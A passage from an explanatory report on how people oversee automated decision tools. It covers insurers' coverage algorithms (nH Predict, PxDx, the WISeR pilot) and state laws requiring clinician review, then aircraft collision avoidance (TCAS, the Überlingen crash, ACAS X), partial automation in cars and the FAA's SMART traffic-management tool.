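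If the allegation is right, the target left employees very little room for judgement. One percent of a 20-day forecast is 4.8 hours, so an employee who had to meet the target for every patient could not grant even one extra day. A target for an employee's average would be a little looser. With 50 patients forecast to stay 20 days each, she could exceed the 1,000-day total by 10 days, but one patient who needed ten extra days would use them all unless another left earlier than forecast. The software would not stop her from recommending a longer stay, but she would have to explain it to her manager.

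UnitedHealth rejects this account. A spokesperson for Optum, the part of UnitedHealth that includes naviHealth, told Becker's that the tool is not used to make coverage determinations (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The company describes it as a care-support tool that it shares with providers and caregivers to help them plan a patient's recovery.

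Even if that description is accurate, the target could still have affected the decision. Suppose a medical director never looks at the forecast and reads only a coordinator's recommendation to end the stay on day 20. If the coordinator chose day 20 because her manager measures her against the forecast, the forecast has influenced the decision through her. To find out whether this happened, the court would need evidence about how the company trained, paid and disciplined its staff.

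Much of the case so far has been a dispute over that evidence. In February 2025 the judge allowed two contract claims to proceed because UnitedHealth had written in its coverage documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would decide. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) then required the company to hand over documents on whether it designed nH Predict to replace doctors' decisions, on the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and on the performance and pay of care coordinators and medical directors. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data.

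UnitedHealth had objected that some requests rested on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict is used to make coverage determinations. The magistrate judge left that question for later, but she cited a Senate investigation which found that the company's denial rate for post-acute care (care after a hospital stay) more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. naviHealth brought its own staff, procedures and software, so we can't tell from this figure which of them caused the rise.

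As of autumn 2026, no court had decided whether the case could go ahead as a class action, or whether nH Predict decided anyone's coverage. In its *Minute Entry* (2026) of 1 September, the court allowed UnitedHealth to file an amended answer and gave the plaintiffs until 14 October to name their experts.

### Why 90 percent reversed is not 90 percent wrong

The complaint alleges that about 90 percent of appealed denials were reversed and that only about 0.2 percent of patients appealed. Social media posts about the case often report the first figure as a "90 percent error rate" for nH Predict. The table applies both alleged rates to 10,000 denials and does the same with HEALTH CARE un-covered's figures for all Medicare Advantage prior authorisation denials in 2023.

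| Of 10,000 denials | nH Predict, as alleged | All Medicare Advantage plans, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Patient appeals | 20 | about 1,200 |
| Insurer or reviewer reverses the denial | 18 | more than 960 |
| Nobody looks again | 9,980 | about 8,800 |

According to the alleged figures, 18 of the 10,000 denials are known to have been reversed. The error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2 percent, if every unappealed denial was correct, to almost 100 percent, if every one was wrong. The appeals alone can't narrow that range, because the people who appeal are not a random sample. Many probably had unusually strong cases or a relative with time to help them appeal, which would make the 90 percent reversal rate among appeals too high for the rest. But some of the patients with the best cases may have been too ill to appeal.

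A reversal doesn't always mean that the first decision was unreasonable. The doctor may have sent better records the second time, or the insurer may have decided that a small bill wasn't worth disputing. HEALTH CARE un-covered reports that when federal investigators examined appealed denials of skilled-nursing stays, about 95 percent ended in approval, compared with 97 percent for requests that naviHealth had processed. The gap is small, so a high reversal rate seems to be common to skilled-nursing denials in general rather than specific to one program.

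Still, when nearly all appealed denials are reversed, the original reviews were probably poor. An insurer could measure how poor by asking independent doctors to review a few hundred randomly chosen denials that were not appealed, but it has little financial reason to do so. Appeals bring wrongful denials back for review, but patients don't appeal approvals, and an uncontested denial saves the insurer money whether or not it was right.

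### PxDx: a hundred hours for 300,000 refusals

Cigna's PxDx shows how a doctor can sign off on a denial with almost no review. PxDx (short for "procedure to diagnosis") checks claims against a fixed list of the diagnoses that justify each test or treatment. It uses no trained model and produces no score. A claim that doesn't match the list goes to a medical director as a proposed denial. Unlike prior authorisation, this happens after the patient has had the care, so the patient risks a bill rather than a missed treatment.

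ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported in March 2023 that Cigna's doctors had used PxDx to refuse more than 300,000 payment requests over two months of 2022. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each case, according to company documents. At that rate, 300,000 refusals would take 100 hours in total. At three minutes a claim, the doctors could have reviewed only 2,000 claims in that time, fewer than 1 percent of the total.

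Cheryl Dopke, a Cigna medical director, denied about 60,000 claims in one month. In a 160-hour working month, she would have had 9.6 seconds for each if she did nothing else. Former Cigna doctors said they approved the denials in batches without opening patient files, and one said that 50 took about ten seconds. Cigna also sent its medical directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases each had handled.

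The system's economics relate to the earlier formula, in which the cost of a review decides which cases a person sees. ProPublica reports that a conventional denial could cost an insurer a few hundred dollars to process, about as much as many of the bills on the PxDx list, and Cigna had often found it cheaper to pay them. Once a doctor could refuse 50 claims in ten seconds, refusing them became cheaper. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list, estimated that this would deny 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim, and added it.

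Cigna expected only 5 percent of patients to appeal a PxDx denial. Axios' *AI lawsuits spread to health* reports that Cigna's customers won about 80 percent of their appeals. At those rates, an insurer that refused 1,000 small bills would have to pay 40 of them.

Nick van Terheyden, a physician, did appeal when Dopke refused to pay for a $350 blood test that had found a vitamin D deficiency. Another Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, although a patient can hardly document one without a test. An outside reviewer sided with him seven months after the test, and Cigna paid. A crude rule might have produced the first denial, but the second shows that a slower review by a person can also go wrong.

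Cigna disputes most of this account. In Cigna (2025), its answer to a class action in California, it denies that PxDx is an "algorithm" but admits that it has used the process to determine whether certain services are medically necessary. In its fullest defence, in the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), it says that it designed PxDx to speed up payment of valid claims, that medical directors looked at the procedure, the diagnosis code and the coverage policy before they signed, and that the 1.2-second figure is inaccurate. It also says that the denial letters gave the reason and explained how to appeal.

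The strongest part of the defence is that the coverage rule alone can justify a refusal. If a plan covers a test only for certain diagnoses and the claim lists a different one, a doctor who studies the two codes for five minutes will learn nothing more, so the refusal may be correct however quickly she signs it. But the patient's file may contain a fact that the codes leave out, and she won't find it if she never opens the file. In the terms used earlier, the list then has an influence close to 1, and her signature adds nothing to the decision.

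Cigna's plans promised that a medical director would determine medical necessity. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025) held that Cigna could not read this as letting an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". At that stage the court had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true, so it has not found that Cigna's doctors worked that way. It also dismissed the plaintiffs' claim for unpaid benefits, which Cigna says was because they could point to nothing in their plans that required coverage. A patient may therefore be able to show that the wrong party made a decision without showing that the decision was wrong.

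Only two named plaintiffs remain in the case after a *Joint Stipulation* (2026) in August removed a third. On 30 October they asked the court to let them represent a class of 3 million Cigna members, as Hoff (2026) reports for Law360. Under a timetable both sides proposed in a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna has until January 2027 to oppose the motion, and the plaintiffs' reply is due in March.

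### WISeR: vendors with a share of the savings

Traditional Medicare has required prior authorisation for few services. Since 1 January 2026, a six-year pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction) has been testing wider use of it in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. Technology companies review requests for treatments the government considers prone to fraud or waste, such as skin substitutes and implanted nerve stimulators.

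The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge, says that appropriately licensed clinicians determine every recommendation for non-payment. Mondaq (2026) notes that this is consistent with a 2024 federal rule that AI should not be the sole basis for denying coverage. As with PxDx, the rule requires a clinician to take the last step but does not specify how much time the clinician has or what information they see.

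How vendors are paid matters more here than a scorecard would. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, says they can collect up to 20 percent of the savings from denied care. A vendor could therefore earn as much as $2,000 if an implant that would have cost $10,000 is refused, and nothing if it is approved. It could increase refusals without ordering anyone to refuse more, either by setting the software to send more requests to review or by hiring clinicians who refuse more often. The strength of this incentive depends partly on whether the vendor loses its share when an appeal succeeds.

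The early figures come from the pilot's critics. HEALTH CARE un-covered, summarising a white paper from the Center for Health & Democracy Education Fund, reports that one contractor in Washington approved 47 percent of the requests it had decided by 30 March. It also describes delays and backlogs and says providers in all six states struggled to get decisions, but it gives no average waiting time. The EFF says that approval rates in Texas were far below the roughly 92 percent typical of Medicare Advantage.

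That comparison is weaker evidence against the pilot than it seems, because Medicare Advantage plans require approval for a broad mix of services, most of them uncontroversial, whereas CMS chose the WISeR list because it suspected that many of the claims were unjustified. A low approval rate might mean that the vendors are catching waste, or that they are refusing good requests because they profit from refusals. It might also reflect incomplete paperwork in the first three months of a new system. Distinguishing between these explanations would require an independent review of a sample of the refusals, broken down by vendor. The EFF sued CMS in March 2026 for records on how the pilot works and performs, and has obtained some documents. The suit doesn't seek to stop the pilot.

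### Laws that require a clinician to decide

Several states have responded by writing the human into the law. California already said that only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues, may refuse a request on grounds of medical necessity. Mondaq describes the newer laws:

| State | What the law requires or forbids |
|---|---|
| Maryland, Nebraska | An insurer may not deny, delay or change care solely on the basis of an automated result |
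| Arizona | Clinical staff must individually review each prior authorisation denial, and medical directors must use independent judgement |
| Indiana | An insurer may not use automation to cut a claim to a cheaper billing code on medical grounds unless a person reviews the patient's record |

These laws would stop an insurer from issuing denials with no clinician involved, but the insurers in the lawsuits say they never did that. A ban on relying "solely" on software is also easy to satisfy, since an insurer can point to the medical director who clicked to approve the denial. California's rule was in force when Cigna's doctors were signing PxDx denials, and the two sides still dispute whether those signatures met it.

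Arizona's and Indiana's laws require more, because they specify what the clinician must do. A duty to review each case individually rules out batches of 50. (Arizona's law covers prior authorisation, so it wouldn't apply to a system like PxDx, which is used after treatment.) At three minutes each, 60,000 individual reviews would take 3,000 hours, or about 19 doctors working full time for a month. If the law also makes the doctor open the patient's record, denying a claim may again cost the insurer more than paying it. An insurer might then go back to paying for the $135 nerve tests without reviewing the claims, which would help those patients even if no reviewer ever caught a mistake.

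The same laws would probably do less for a patient such as Lokken. The families named in his case together paid about $220,000, so an insurer could afford to review every stay carefully and still save money by ending some stays early. State law may not apply to such patients, because federal law overrode several state claims in the Minnesota case. Norman and Tahir report that the Trump administration also wants to override state regulation of AI.

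The provisions that Mondaq describes also do not set a minimum time for a review or forbid managers to judge staff by how closely they match a forecast. A medical director under pressure to clear her queue could open each file, as the law requires, and still approve nearly every denial. A later section describes how an insurer can test whether reviewers in that position catch errors. To change the outcome, a legislature could require such tests or ban targets tied to a model's forecast.

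## Collision warnings and supervised driving: when there is no time to weigh the advice

The insurers in the last section could have given their reviewers more time, but nobody can give more time to the pilots of two airliners flying towards each other. If each is flying at 480 nautical miles an hour, they cover the last eight nautical miles between them in 30 seconds. Large aircraft therefore carry a system that works out which should climb and which should descend, and pilots have to follow its advice at once.

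### How TCAS II works

The established system is TCAS II (Traffic alert and Collision Avoidance System). At least 25,000 aircraft carry it, according to the *ACAS Guide* (2025) from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. It is a last resort for when air traffic control has failed to keep aircraft apart, and it works independently of any equipment on the ground. It uses fixed rules written by engineers, not machine learning.

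An airliner has a transponder, a radio that replies automatically to queries. TCAS queries nearby aircraft about once a second. The delay before a reply arrives gives the distance to the other aircraft, and the reply itself contains its altitude. TCAS then estimates how long the two have until they are closest:

time to closest approach = distance / closing speed.

TCAS times its alerts by how soon two aircraft could meet, not by how far apart they are. Two airliners closing at 960 knots could meet in 30 seconds from eight miles apart, while an airliner and a light aircraft closing at 480 knots would take 30 seconds from four miles. An alert at a fixed distance would give the two airliners half as much time.

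The pilots usually get a traffic advisory 20 to 48 seconds before closest approach. They look for the other aircraft and prepare to act, but they must not manoeuvre yet. If the danger persists, a resolution advisory follows, typically 15 to 35 seconds before closest approach. A recorded voice announces "Climb, climb", for example, and the instruments show how fast to climb. The pilot should respond within 5 seconds, or within 2.5 seconds if the advisory later changes direction or becomes more urgent.

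A pilot who hesitates after a collision warning has less time to climb clear of the other aircraft. At 1,500 feet a minute, an aircraft climbs 25 feet a second. If the warning comes 25 seconds before closest approach, a pilot who is climbing at that rate after 5 seconds gains 500 feet in the time left, but one who takes 15 seconds gains only 250.

If both aircraft have TCAS, their advisories must not send them the same way. The first system to pick a direction transmits a restriction to the other, such as "do not pass above", and the other then picks the opposite direction. If both pick the same direction at the same moment, the aircraft with the higher identification code reverses its advisory. Neither crew takes part in this exchange or can see what the other crew is about to do.

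### Überlingen, 1 July 2002

The FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* describes two aircraft that collided over southern Germany one night in 2002. A Tupolev was carrying 69 people from Moscow to Barcelona, and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft with two pilots was flying from Bergamo to Brussels. Both had TCAS II and had been flying at 36,000 feet.

1. Each crew received a traffic advisory.
2. The controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend.
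3. Within seconds, the two TCAS units issued coordinated advisories, for the Tupolev to climb and for the Boeing to descend. The controller did not know about either.
4. The Boeing's crew followed their advisory and descended.
5. The Tupolev's crew had two conflicting instructions. *View of the events (last minute)*, an appendix to the German accident report, records one of them pointing out that "It says 'climb'" and another answering that "He is guiding us down", meaning the controller. They descended.
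6. At 21:35:24 (UTC), the Tupolev's advisory became "increase climb". Eight seconds later the aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, and all 71 people died.

The planes collided because the Tupolev's crew followed the controller's plan while the Boeing's crew followed the TCAS plan. The controller's plan might well have worked if the Boeing had stayed level, and the TCAS plan would probably have worked if the Tupolev had climbed.

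The German investigators, the BFU, found that the international rules on TCAS, and the national rules and manuals based on them, were incomplete and partly contradictory, as Aviation Safety Network reports. The air traffic company, Skyguide, had also for years let one controller work alone during quiet periods at night while another rested. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* adds that regulators and equipment makers had interpreted the ambiguous rules differently. It would therefore be unfair to blame the collision only on the disobedience of the Tupolev's crew, who had seconds to settle a question that the authorities had left open for years.

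There had also been a warning in January 2001, when a controller in Japan told a Boeing 747 to descend while its TCAS advisory was to climb. The crew descended, and so did a DC-10 whose own advisory was to descend. The two aircraft had 677 people on board. The pilots saw each other's aircraft and swerved at the last moment, injuring 100 people on the 747.

### Why pilots must follow the advisory

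Guidance from IATA, the airlines' trade association, now tells pilots to follow a resolution advisory even when it conflicts with a controller's instruction (*Performance assessment of pilot compliance to TCAS using FDM*). Once a pilot reports an advisory, the controller must not try to change the aircraft's path. ICAO (2022), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, stresses that pilots must avoid manoeuvres opposite to an advisory, particularly when the two aircraft have coordinated.

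The possible outcomes at Überlingen show why coordination matters so much.

| | Boeing descends | Boeing climbs |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev climbs** | They move apart | Both climb |
| **Tupolev descends** | Both descend | They move apart |

Whether a direction is safe depends on which way the other aircraft goes. Suppose the Boeing's crew follow their advisory with probability *q* and otherwise do the opposite. The Tupolev's crew then move away from the Boeing with probability *q* if they follow their own advisory, and 1 − *q* if they don't. They should follow it whenever *q* is above one half, and departing from it becomes more dangerous as other pilots obey more reliably. A loan officer who overrides a model on a hunch risks one bad loan, but a pilot who does so also undermines the other crew's attempt to avoid a collision.

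EUROCONTROL points out that a crew who ignore a coordinated advisory still restrict the other aircraft's choice of direction. The other aircraft may then be worse protected than if the first had carried no TCAS.

A controller is also poorly placed to intervene. Ground radar typically updates every 4 to 10 seconds, while TCAS updates once a second, and the controller may not know about an advisory until a pilot reports it. Some countries send advisories to controllers' screens automatically, but these can arrive several seconds late and may be out of date by then.

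Regulators settled the exceptions to the duty to obey in advance. Warnings of a stall, wind shear or the ground take priority over a collision advisory, and a pilot need not follow an advisory that would endanger the aircraft. But a pilot who can't follow an advisory to climb must still not descend.

### When pilots don't comply

Pilots have some reason to doubt these advisories. When the advisory appeared, the aircraft in over two thirds of European cases still had the separation that controllers are required to keep. Many of these cases involve an aircraft climbing quickly towards an altitude 1,000 feet below another. TCAS has no access to the autopilot's settings, so it can't detect that the aircraft is about to level off.

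Most of the sepsis alerts were also false, but the consequences here are very different. A needless advisory usually moves an aircraft a few hundred feet. If a collision is 100,000 times as bad as that, the earlier formula justifies a manoeuvre when the chance of collision is as low as 1 in 100,001. Ignoring an advisory can therefore be a mistake even when the pilot correctly believes that most are unnecessary. EUROCONTROL adds that nobody can reliably tell which advisories were unnecessary until they have studied the recordings.

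EUROCONTROL gives three main reasons why pilots still do not always follow advisories. Some misunderstand the display or the spoken alert, some give priority to the controller, and some rely on what they can see. A pilot looking out of the window may have found the wrong aircraft, or the right one just before it responds to its own advisory. The traffic display is not much help, because its bearings can be off by up to 30 degrees. With an error that large, an aircraft five miles away would appear about two and a half miles from its true position.

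Misunderstandings can be the designers' fault. One older TCAS advisory, "Adjust vertical speed, adjust", always meant that the pilot should climb or descend more slowly. A EUROCONTROL study of French airspace in 2004 and 2005 found 15 cases in which pilots did the opposite. The next version of TCAS replaced the phrase with "Level off, level off". The 15 cases don't show how common the error was, but they were enough to show that the wording was dangerous. Changing it was probably more effective than telling pilots to listen more carefully.

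IATA and EUROCONTROL have jointly published a method that airlines can use to grade pilots' responses from flight recorder data. Compliance is still an imperfect measure of whether the advice had any effect, for the same reason that loan officers' agreement was. Some advisories only tell the pilot to avoid vertical speeds that the aircraft is not flying anyway, so a pilot who never noticed the advisory would still comply with it.

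TCAS also had a fault at Überlingen. The version on both aircraft could reverse its advisories if one crew did not respond, but not while the aircraft stayed within 100 feet of each other's altitude, as they can when both descend together. Investigators found eight more such cases in European airspace over the next five years. The current version, 7.1, detects this situation and reverses the complying crew's advisory if at least 10 seconds have passed since the first advisory and at least 4 remain.

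### ACAS X: advice worked out in advance

Better advice would give pilots fewer reasons to ignore it. The FAA has funded a successor, ACAS X, since 2009, partly to reduce unnecessary advisories. It replaces hand-written rules with a large table of numbers that a computer calculates before the aircraft flies.

The calculation starts with a model of how aircraft move and how likely each movement is. Designers put a cost on a collision and much smaller costs on an advisory, a reversal and other disruptions. Dynamic programming then works backwards from the moment of closest approach. For each situation *s*, the lowest expected cost is

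V(s) = the minimum over actions a of [ c(s, a) + Σ P(s′ | s, a) × V(s′) ]

where c is the immediate cost of an action, P is the chance that it leads to situation s′, and V(s′) is the cost already calculated for that later situation.

In an invented example, a collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory a penalty of 10. At the last moment when climbing would help, the chance of a collision is 5 percent without an advisory and 0.5 percent with one. The expected penalty is therefore 50 without an advisory and 10 + 5 = 15 with one, so ACAS X would issue it.

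One step earlier, an advisory would reduce the chance of collision to 0.1 percent, for a total cost of 11. Waiting has a cost of 0 if the other aircraft levels off and the 15 just calculated if it keeps coming. With a 20 percent chance that it keeps coming, the expected cost of waiting is 3, which is less than 11, so ACAS X would stay silent. With an 80 percent chance, the expected cost is 12, so ACAS X would issue the advisory at once. The method can therefore hold back an alert when there will probably be time to give it later.

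In flight, ACAS X estimates the positions and speeds of the aircraft about once a second, allows for sensor errors, and looks up the best action in a table. No pilot could check that calculation in the time available. Human judgement comes earlier, when designers choose the penalties for different outcomes and test the table against huge numbers of simulated encounters.

Such tables can take up a lot of memory, particularly in the version for unmanned aircraft, so researchers have trained neural networks to reproduce them in much less space. This is machine learning, although the network learns from the table and not from records of real flights. A network is harder to check because engineers can inspect any entry in a table, but a network could be right in every situation they tested and wrong in one between them. Researchers have therefore developed ways to prove mathematically that a network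 never gives certain kinds of bad advice anywhere in a given range of situations.

European regulators approved ACAS Xa, the version for airliners, in March 2025. The following month, EUROCONTROL said it was unclear when the first aircraft equipped with it would fly in Europe.

### Letting the autopilot fly the manoeuvre

With most TCAS installations, the pilot disconnects the autopilot and flies the manoeuvre by hand. Airbus offers a function that lets the autopilot fly it while the pilot watches, so the system carries out the manoeuvre unless a person stops it, rather than only proposing it. The manoeuvre starts within 3 to 5 seconds, depending on how sharply the aircraft then accelerates. All A350s and A380s have the function, and in September 2021 it was active on about a third of A330s and a third of A320-family aircraft.

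EUROCONTROL says the function is designed to perform at least as well as a pilot flying by hand. It should prevent slow responses and the kind of misunderstanding that "Adjust vertical speed" caused. The pilot can still disconnect it and deliberately depart from the advice.

Another Airbus function reduces unnecessary resolution advisories. If a traffic advisory appears as the aircraft nears its assigned altitude, the autopilot climbs or descends more gently, and often no resolution advisory follows. Pilots then get fewer false alarms and have less reason to distrust the advisories.

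### Supervised driving

A car with partial automation (Level 2 on the scale of SAE International, an engineering body) steers, accelerates and brakes, while the driver watches the road and takes over when necessary. In a cockpit, TCAS monitors the sky and alerts the pilots to danger. The driver instead has to monitor the car continuously and may get no alert when the car misses a hazard, so the driver's typical mistake is an omission error.

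The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) describes two night-time crashes in 2024, each involving a Ford Mustang Mach-E in its hands-free mode, BlueCruise. In San Antonio, a Ford doing about 75 mph hit a car that had stopped in the centre lane and killed its driver. In Philadelphia, another doing about 72 mph in a 45 mph work zone hit two stopped cars and killed both drivers. Neither the Ford drivers nor their cars' systems braked or steered before impact. In both cases, a driver ahead had just swerved around the obstacle.

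BlueCruise may have been working as designed. Ford had designed its adaptive cruise control not to slow for stationary vehicles above 65 mph, because the system might mistake a sign or a bridge for a car and brake for no reason. Automatic emergency braking, a separate system, could still act, but only when it detected a hazard with high confidence. These are threshold decisions like those described earlier. Ford accepted more misses to avoid false alarms and left the driver to catch the misses. The owner's manual did not mention the 65 mph limit.

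Drivers need time to do that. At 75 mph a car travels 110 feet a second. If a driver takes 3 seconds to look up, recognise a stopped car and brake, the Ford covers 330 feet before it begins to slow, and hard braking takes roughly another 260. The driver has to start reacting more than 5 seconds before the Ford would reach the stopped car. The 3 seconds is an assumption, and a driver absorbed in a phone may need much longer.

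Ford's cars have a camera that tracks the driver's eyes, but it alerted drivers only after they had looked away for 5 continuous seconds. In the last 5 seconds before the San Antonio crash, the driver looked at the console for 1.4, 1.6 and 1.0 seconds. In between, he glanced at the road for 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 seconds. Each glance restarted the timer, even though it was too short for him to take in the stopped car.

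Euro NCAP, which rates car safety in Europe, gives its top ratings only to cars that can also add up a driver's short glances away from the road. Its limit is 10 seconds of looking away in any 30, and the driver must look at the road for 2 seconds to reset the count. The San Antonio driver had looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, so he would have exceeded that limit. But another warning might not have saved anyone, since he had already received two, 29 and 8 seconds before the crash.

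The Philadelphia driver was impaired by alcohol and had probably been using her phone. The camera recorded her as looking through the windscreen for the last 5 seconds. When investigators had someone hold a phone at the top of the steering wheel in a similar car, the system classified looking at the phone as looking at the road. Like the record of the loan officer who had a file open for three minutes, the record of where her eyes were pointed did not show what she had noticed.

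Other research suggests these drivers were not unusual. The NTSB cites studies in which drivers using partial automation looked away for longer and did more unrelated tasks than when driving manually. In one survey, between 12 and 52 percent of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their car as fully self-driving. In another study, the cars required hands on the wheel, and drivers received a hands-off warning every 3.2 miles on average.

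Smoother automation can make this worse. Drivers did more unrelated tasks with newer systems that could steer for longer without help than with older systems from the same manufacturer. They stayed more engaged when they shared the steering with the car and it followed the centre of the lane less precisely. Small, visible imperfections in the steering may remind drivers that they need to watch the car.

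None of this shows that partial automation causes more crashes than ordinary driving. Two crashes are too few to tell, and the national database is unreliable for this comparison. Tesla accounts for about 85 percent of the incidents reported there, which the NTSB attributes partly to how manufacturers learn of crashes. Ford learned of one of these two from a message board. A fair comparison would need complete reports and the number of miles driven on similar roads with the automation engaged.

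### Oversight before the emergency

Binding advice works in the cockpit because the system has better information than the pilot, a false alarm does little harm, and another crew may be relying on the response. If any of these conditions fails, the case for obedience is weaker. For example, a driver should not have to accept hard braking when the car mistakes a bridge for an obstacle. Obedience also exposes people to the system's faults. At Überlingen, the Boeing's crew followed their TCAS advisory and died, partly because the system could not reverse it.

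If the person in the cockpit or the car can't safely judge the advice, someone else has to judge it beforehand. For TCAS, this means common technical standards, simulations and the study of recorded advisories, which led to the changes in version 7.1. The United States has no comparable federal guidelines for partial automation in cars. The NTSB has asked the Department of Transportation to write some. It also wants the road safety regulator to require cars to record what their automation was doing and to detect repeated short glances.

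Rules for switching a system off also matter, because they apply when people still have time to think. Under European rules, airlines generally have 10 days to repair a broken TCAS, though Germany allows only 3. Pilots may turn off resolution advisories only in approved circumstances, such as some engine failures. A Ford driver, by contrast, could turn off automatic emergency braking for the rest of a trip and keep using BlueCruise. The NTSB wants Ford to prevent this in new vehicles and to limit how far above the speed limit the system can cruise. Emergency braking was on in both crashes but did not react, so a ban on disabling it would not have prevented either. Cars would also need emergency braking that responds to stationary vehicles at night and at motorway speed, which a recent federal standard covers.

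## Managing air, rail and road traffic: tools that choose which options people see

TCAS gives a pilot seconds to avoid one other aircraft. The people who manage traffic across a whole country work hours ahead, so they have time to question the advice they get. But there are far more possible plans than anyone could read, so software has to discard nearly all of them before a person sees any.

### Balancing demand against capacity

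Air traffic controllers keep individual aircraft a safe distance apart, while traffic managers try to prevent more aircraft from reaching a controller or runway than either can handle. According to the FAA, about 5,000 aircraft are in American skies at the busiest times. Its command center works with airlines and local facilities to manage the flow. It can reroute flights, require a set distance between aircraft on the same route ("miles-in-trail"), give flights later departure times (a ground delay program), or temporarily hold all flights to an airport on the ground (a ground stop).

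Suppose thunderstorms will leave room for only 40 flights in a block of airspace that 46 plan to cross between 4 and 5 p.m. A planning tool would typically work through five steps:

1. It forecasts the weather, the demand and the capacity.
2. It searches for changes to routes and departure times that would bring the number down to 40.
3. It scores the solutions by an objective, which is a formula for what counts as a good plan, and ranks them.
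4. It shows the best one, or the best few.
5. A manager accepts one, amends it or rejects them all.

There are more than nine million ways to choose which six of the 46 flights to move, even before considering where to send them. A manager working alone would look at the few that experience suggests. The tool will probably give her a better selection, but the first four steps have already determined which plans she sees. A mistake in the forecast is particularly hard to spot from the list. If the storm will actually leave room for all 46 flights, every plan on the screen will still move six of them unnecessarily.

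### The FAA's SMART tool

SMART is an attempt to do this for the whole United States. In June 2026 the FAA gave Air Space Intelligence a 12-year contract worth nearly $876 million, as FedScoop's *FAA brings on AI, software partner for ATC modernization* reports. The company beat two larger competitors, Palantir and Thales, according to The Star's *FAA taps Air Space Intelligence for AI traffic control tool* (2026).

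The U.S. Department of Transportation's *MODERN SKIES* (2026) describes the two systems the contract covers. The first is a new data system for the command center, which will replace decades-old software. The second, SMART, works within that system and uses its data to propose changes to routes and times before aircraft depart.

The company had already built a similar tool, Flyways, for airline dispatchers, the staff who plan flights and support them from the ground. Alaska Airlines has used it since 2021. Rose (2026), in *The FAA wants to reboot the nation's airspace*, describes dispatchers who look at several options, try out ideas and pick a route. They were sceptical at first, but a manager at the airline says they accepted the tool fairly quickly once they saw results. By Alaska's own figures, Flyways saves roughly a million gallons of fuel a year. However, an airline choosing routes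 for its own flights has an easier task than an agency that must divide airspace among all airlines.

SMART uses airline schedules and airport capacity as well as weather, traffic and staffing data. It can't command an aircraft. Davis reports in *What is the SMART AI tool used in American airports?* that it uses predictive machine learning rather than generative AI, and that staff at a dedicated center review its recommendations around the clock.

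A suggestion then goes through the command center to local managers, who can "accept or pass", according to the FAA, quoted in MeriTalk's *FAA Rolls Out AI-Enabled Air Traffic Control Tool at DC Airports*. If they accept, the airline can still decline it, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *Atlanta one of first to see new AI air traffic control tool* (2026). So at least four groups of people have a chance to stop a bad suggestion.

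Phillip Buckendorf, who runs Air Space Intelligence, puts it more strongly in KUNR's *Do AI and air traffic control mix?*: "The machine never makes a decision." If a decision means the last step, he is right. But all four groups are reviewing what the software proposed. They can remove a bad reroute from the list, but they can't restore a good one that the software ranked too low to show, unless they work it out for themselves as they did before. (Aviation regulators have their own levels for how much a tool leaves to people, which a later section covers.)

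### Objections from staff and Congress

The controllers' union had no part in designing or testing SMART and says it therefore can't comment on the tool's effect on its members' work. It doesn't seem to oppose the idea. AVweb's *FAA SMART Airspace Tool Could Demo In September* quotes the union's president as saying in April 2026 that controllers had lacked a system for managing the national airspace "before the day even begins". An official of the dispatchers' union, who is a Delta dispatcher, told The Atlanta Journal-Constitution that "we don't know yet" what the effect will be.

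Members of Congress have been more hostile. Don Beyer, whose Virginia district includes Reagan National airport, said at the launch that the FAA should not use his constituents as "guinea pigs". *Transportation works to ease fears about new AI air traffic control tool* (Graham, 2026) reports that a conversation with Bryan Bedford, the head of the FAA, eased some of Beyer's worries. But he still signed an October letter in which more than two dozen House Democrats asked the FAA to pause the tool. FedScoop's *House Democrats push FAA to pause AI tool deployed in DC airspace* quotes their claim that frontline safety workers had heard about the rollout only days ahead or not at all.

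A second group of House Democrats asked Congress's audit office to investigate. MeriTalk's *House Democrats Seek GAO Audit of FAA’s AI-Based Air Traffic Tools* reports their concern that SMART might "hallucinate safety-critical information". "Hallucinate" usually describes language models making things up, so it fits a forecasting tool poorly, although a forecast can be wrong. SMART doesn't keep aircraft apart, and Bedford says it runs separately from the systems controllers use to do so.

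The complaint about training seems stronger, because a manager who doesn't know the software's criteria for a good route will struggle to tell when to change one.

The nationwide expansion on 10 November came 50 days into a planned 90-day validation period, and 24 House Democrats complained about this in a letter two weeks later. At a hearing on 1 December, Bedford said that airspace users had asked to try the tool on routes outside the capital region and that the agency was still validating it with airlines. MeriTalk's *FAA Chief Says SMART Tool Is Still in Validation* reports that a congressman asked him which benchmarks would show that SMART was ready to expand. Bedford mentioned a safety officer embedded in the project but named no benchmarks.

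### Results since the launch

The FAA said when it announced the expansion that the 180 flights rerouted so far had saved an average of 10 minutes and nearly 80 gallons of fuel each. The total is 30 hours of flying time, from fewer than four rerouted flights a day. Infobae's *Estados Unidos usará IA en todo su espacio aéreo para reordenar vuelos* (2026) notes that the agency did not explain how it calculated the savings or what it compared them with. The comparison matters because nobody can observe how a rerouted flight would have gone on its old route. If the storm would have moved off in time, or a controller would have offered a shortcut anyway, the reroute saved less than the estimate.

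Bedford told the hearing that SMART's forecasts could have helped planners route flights around a storm that moved faster than the FAA's weather picture showed. The storm forced 19 flights bound for Reagan National to divert. He may be right, but checking would require running SMART on the data available that morning.

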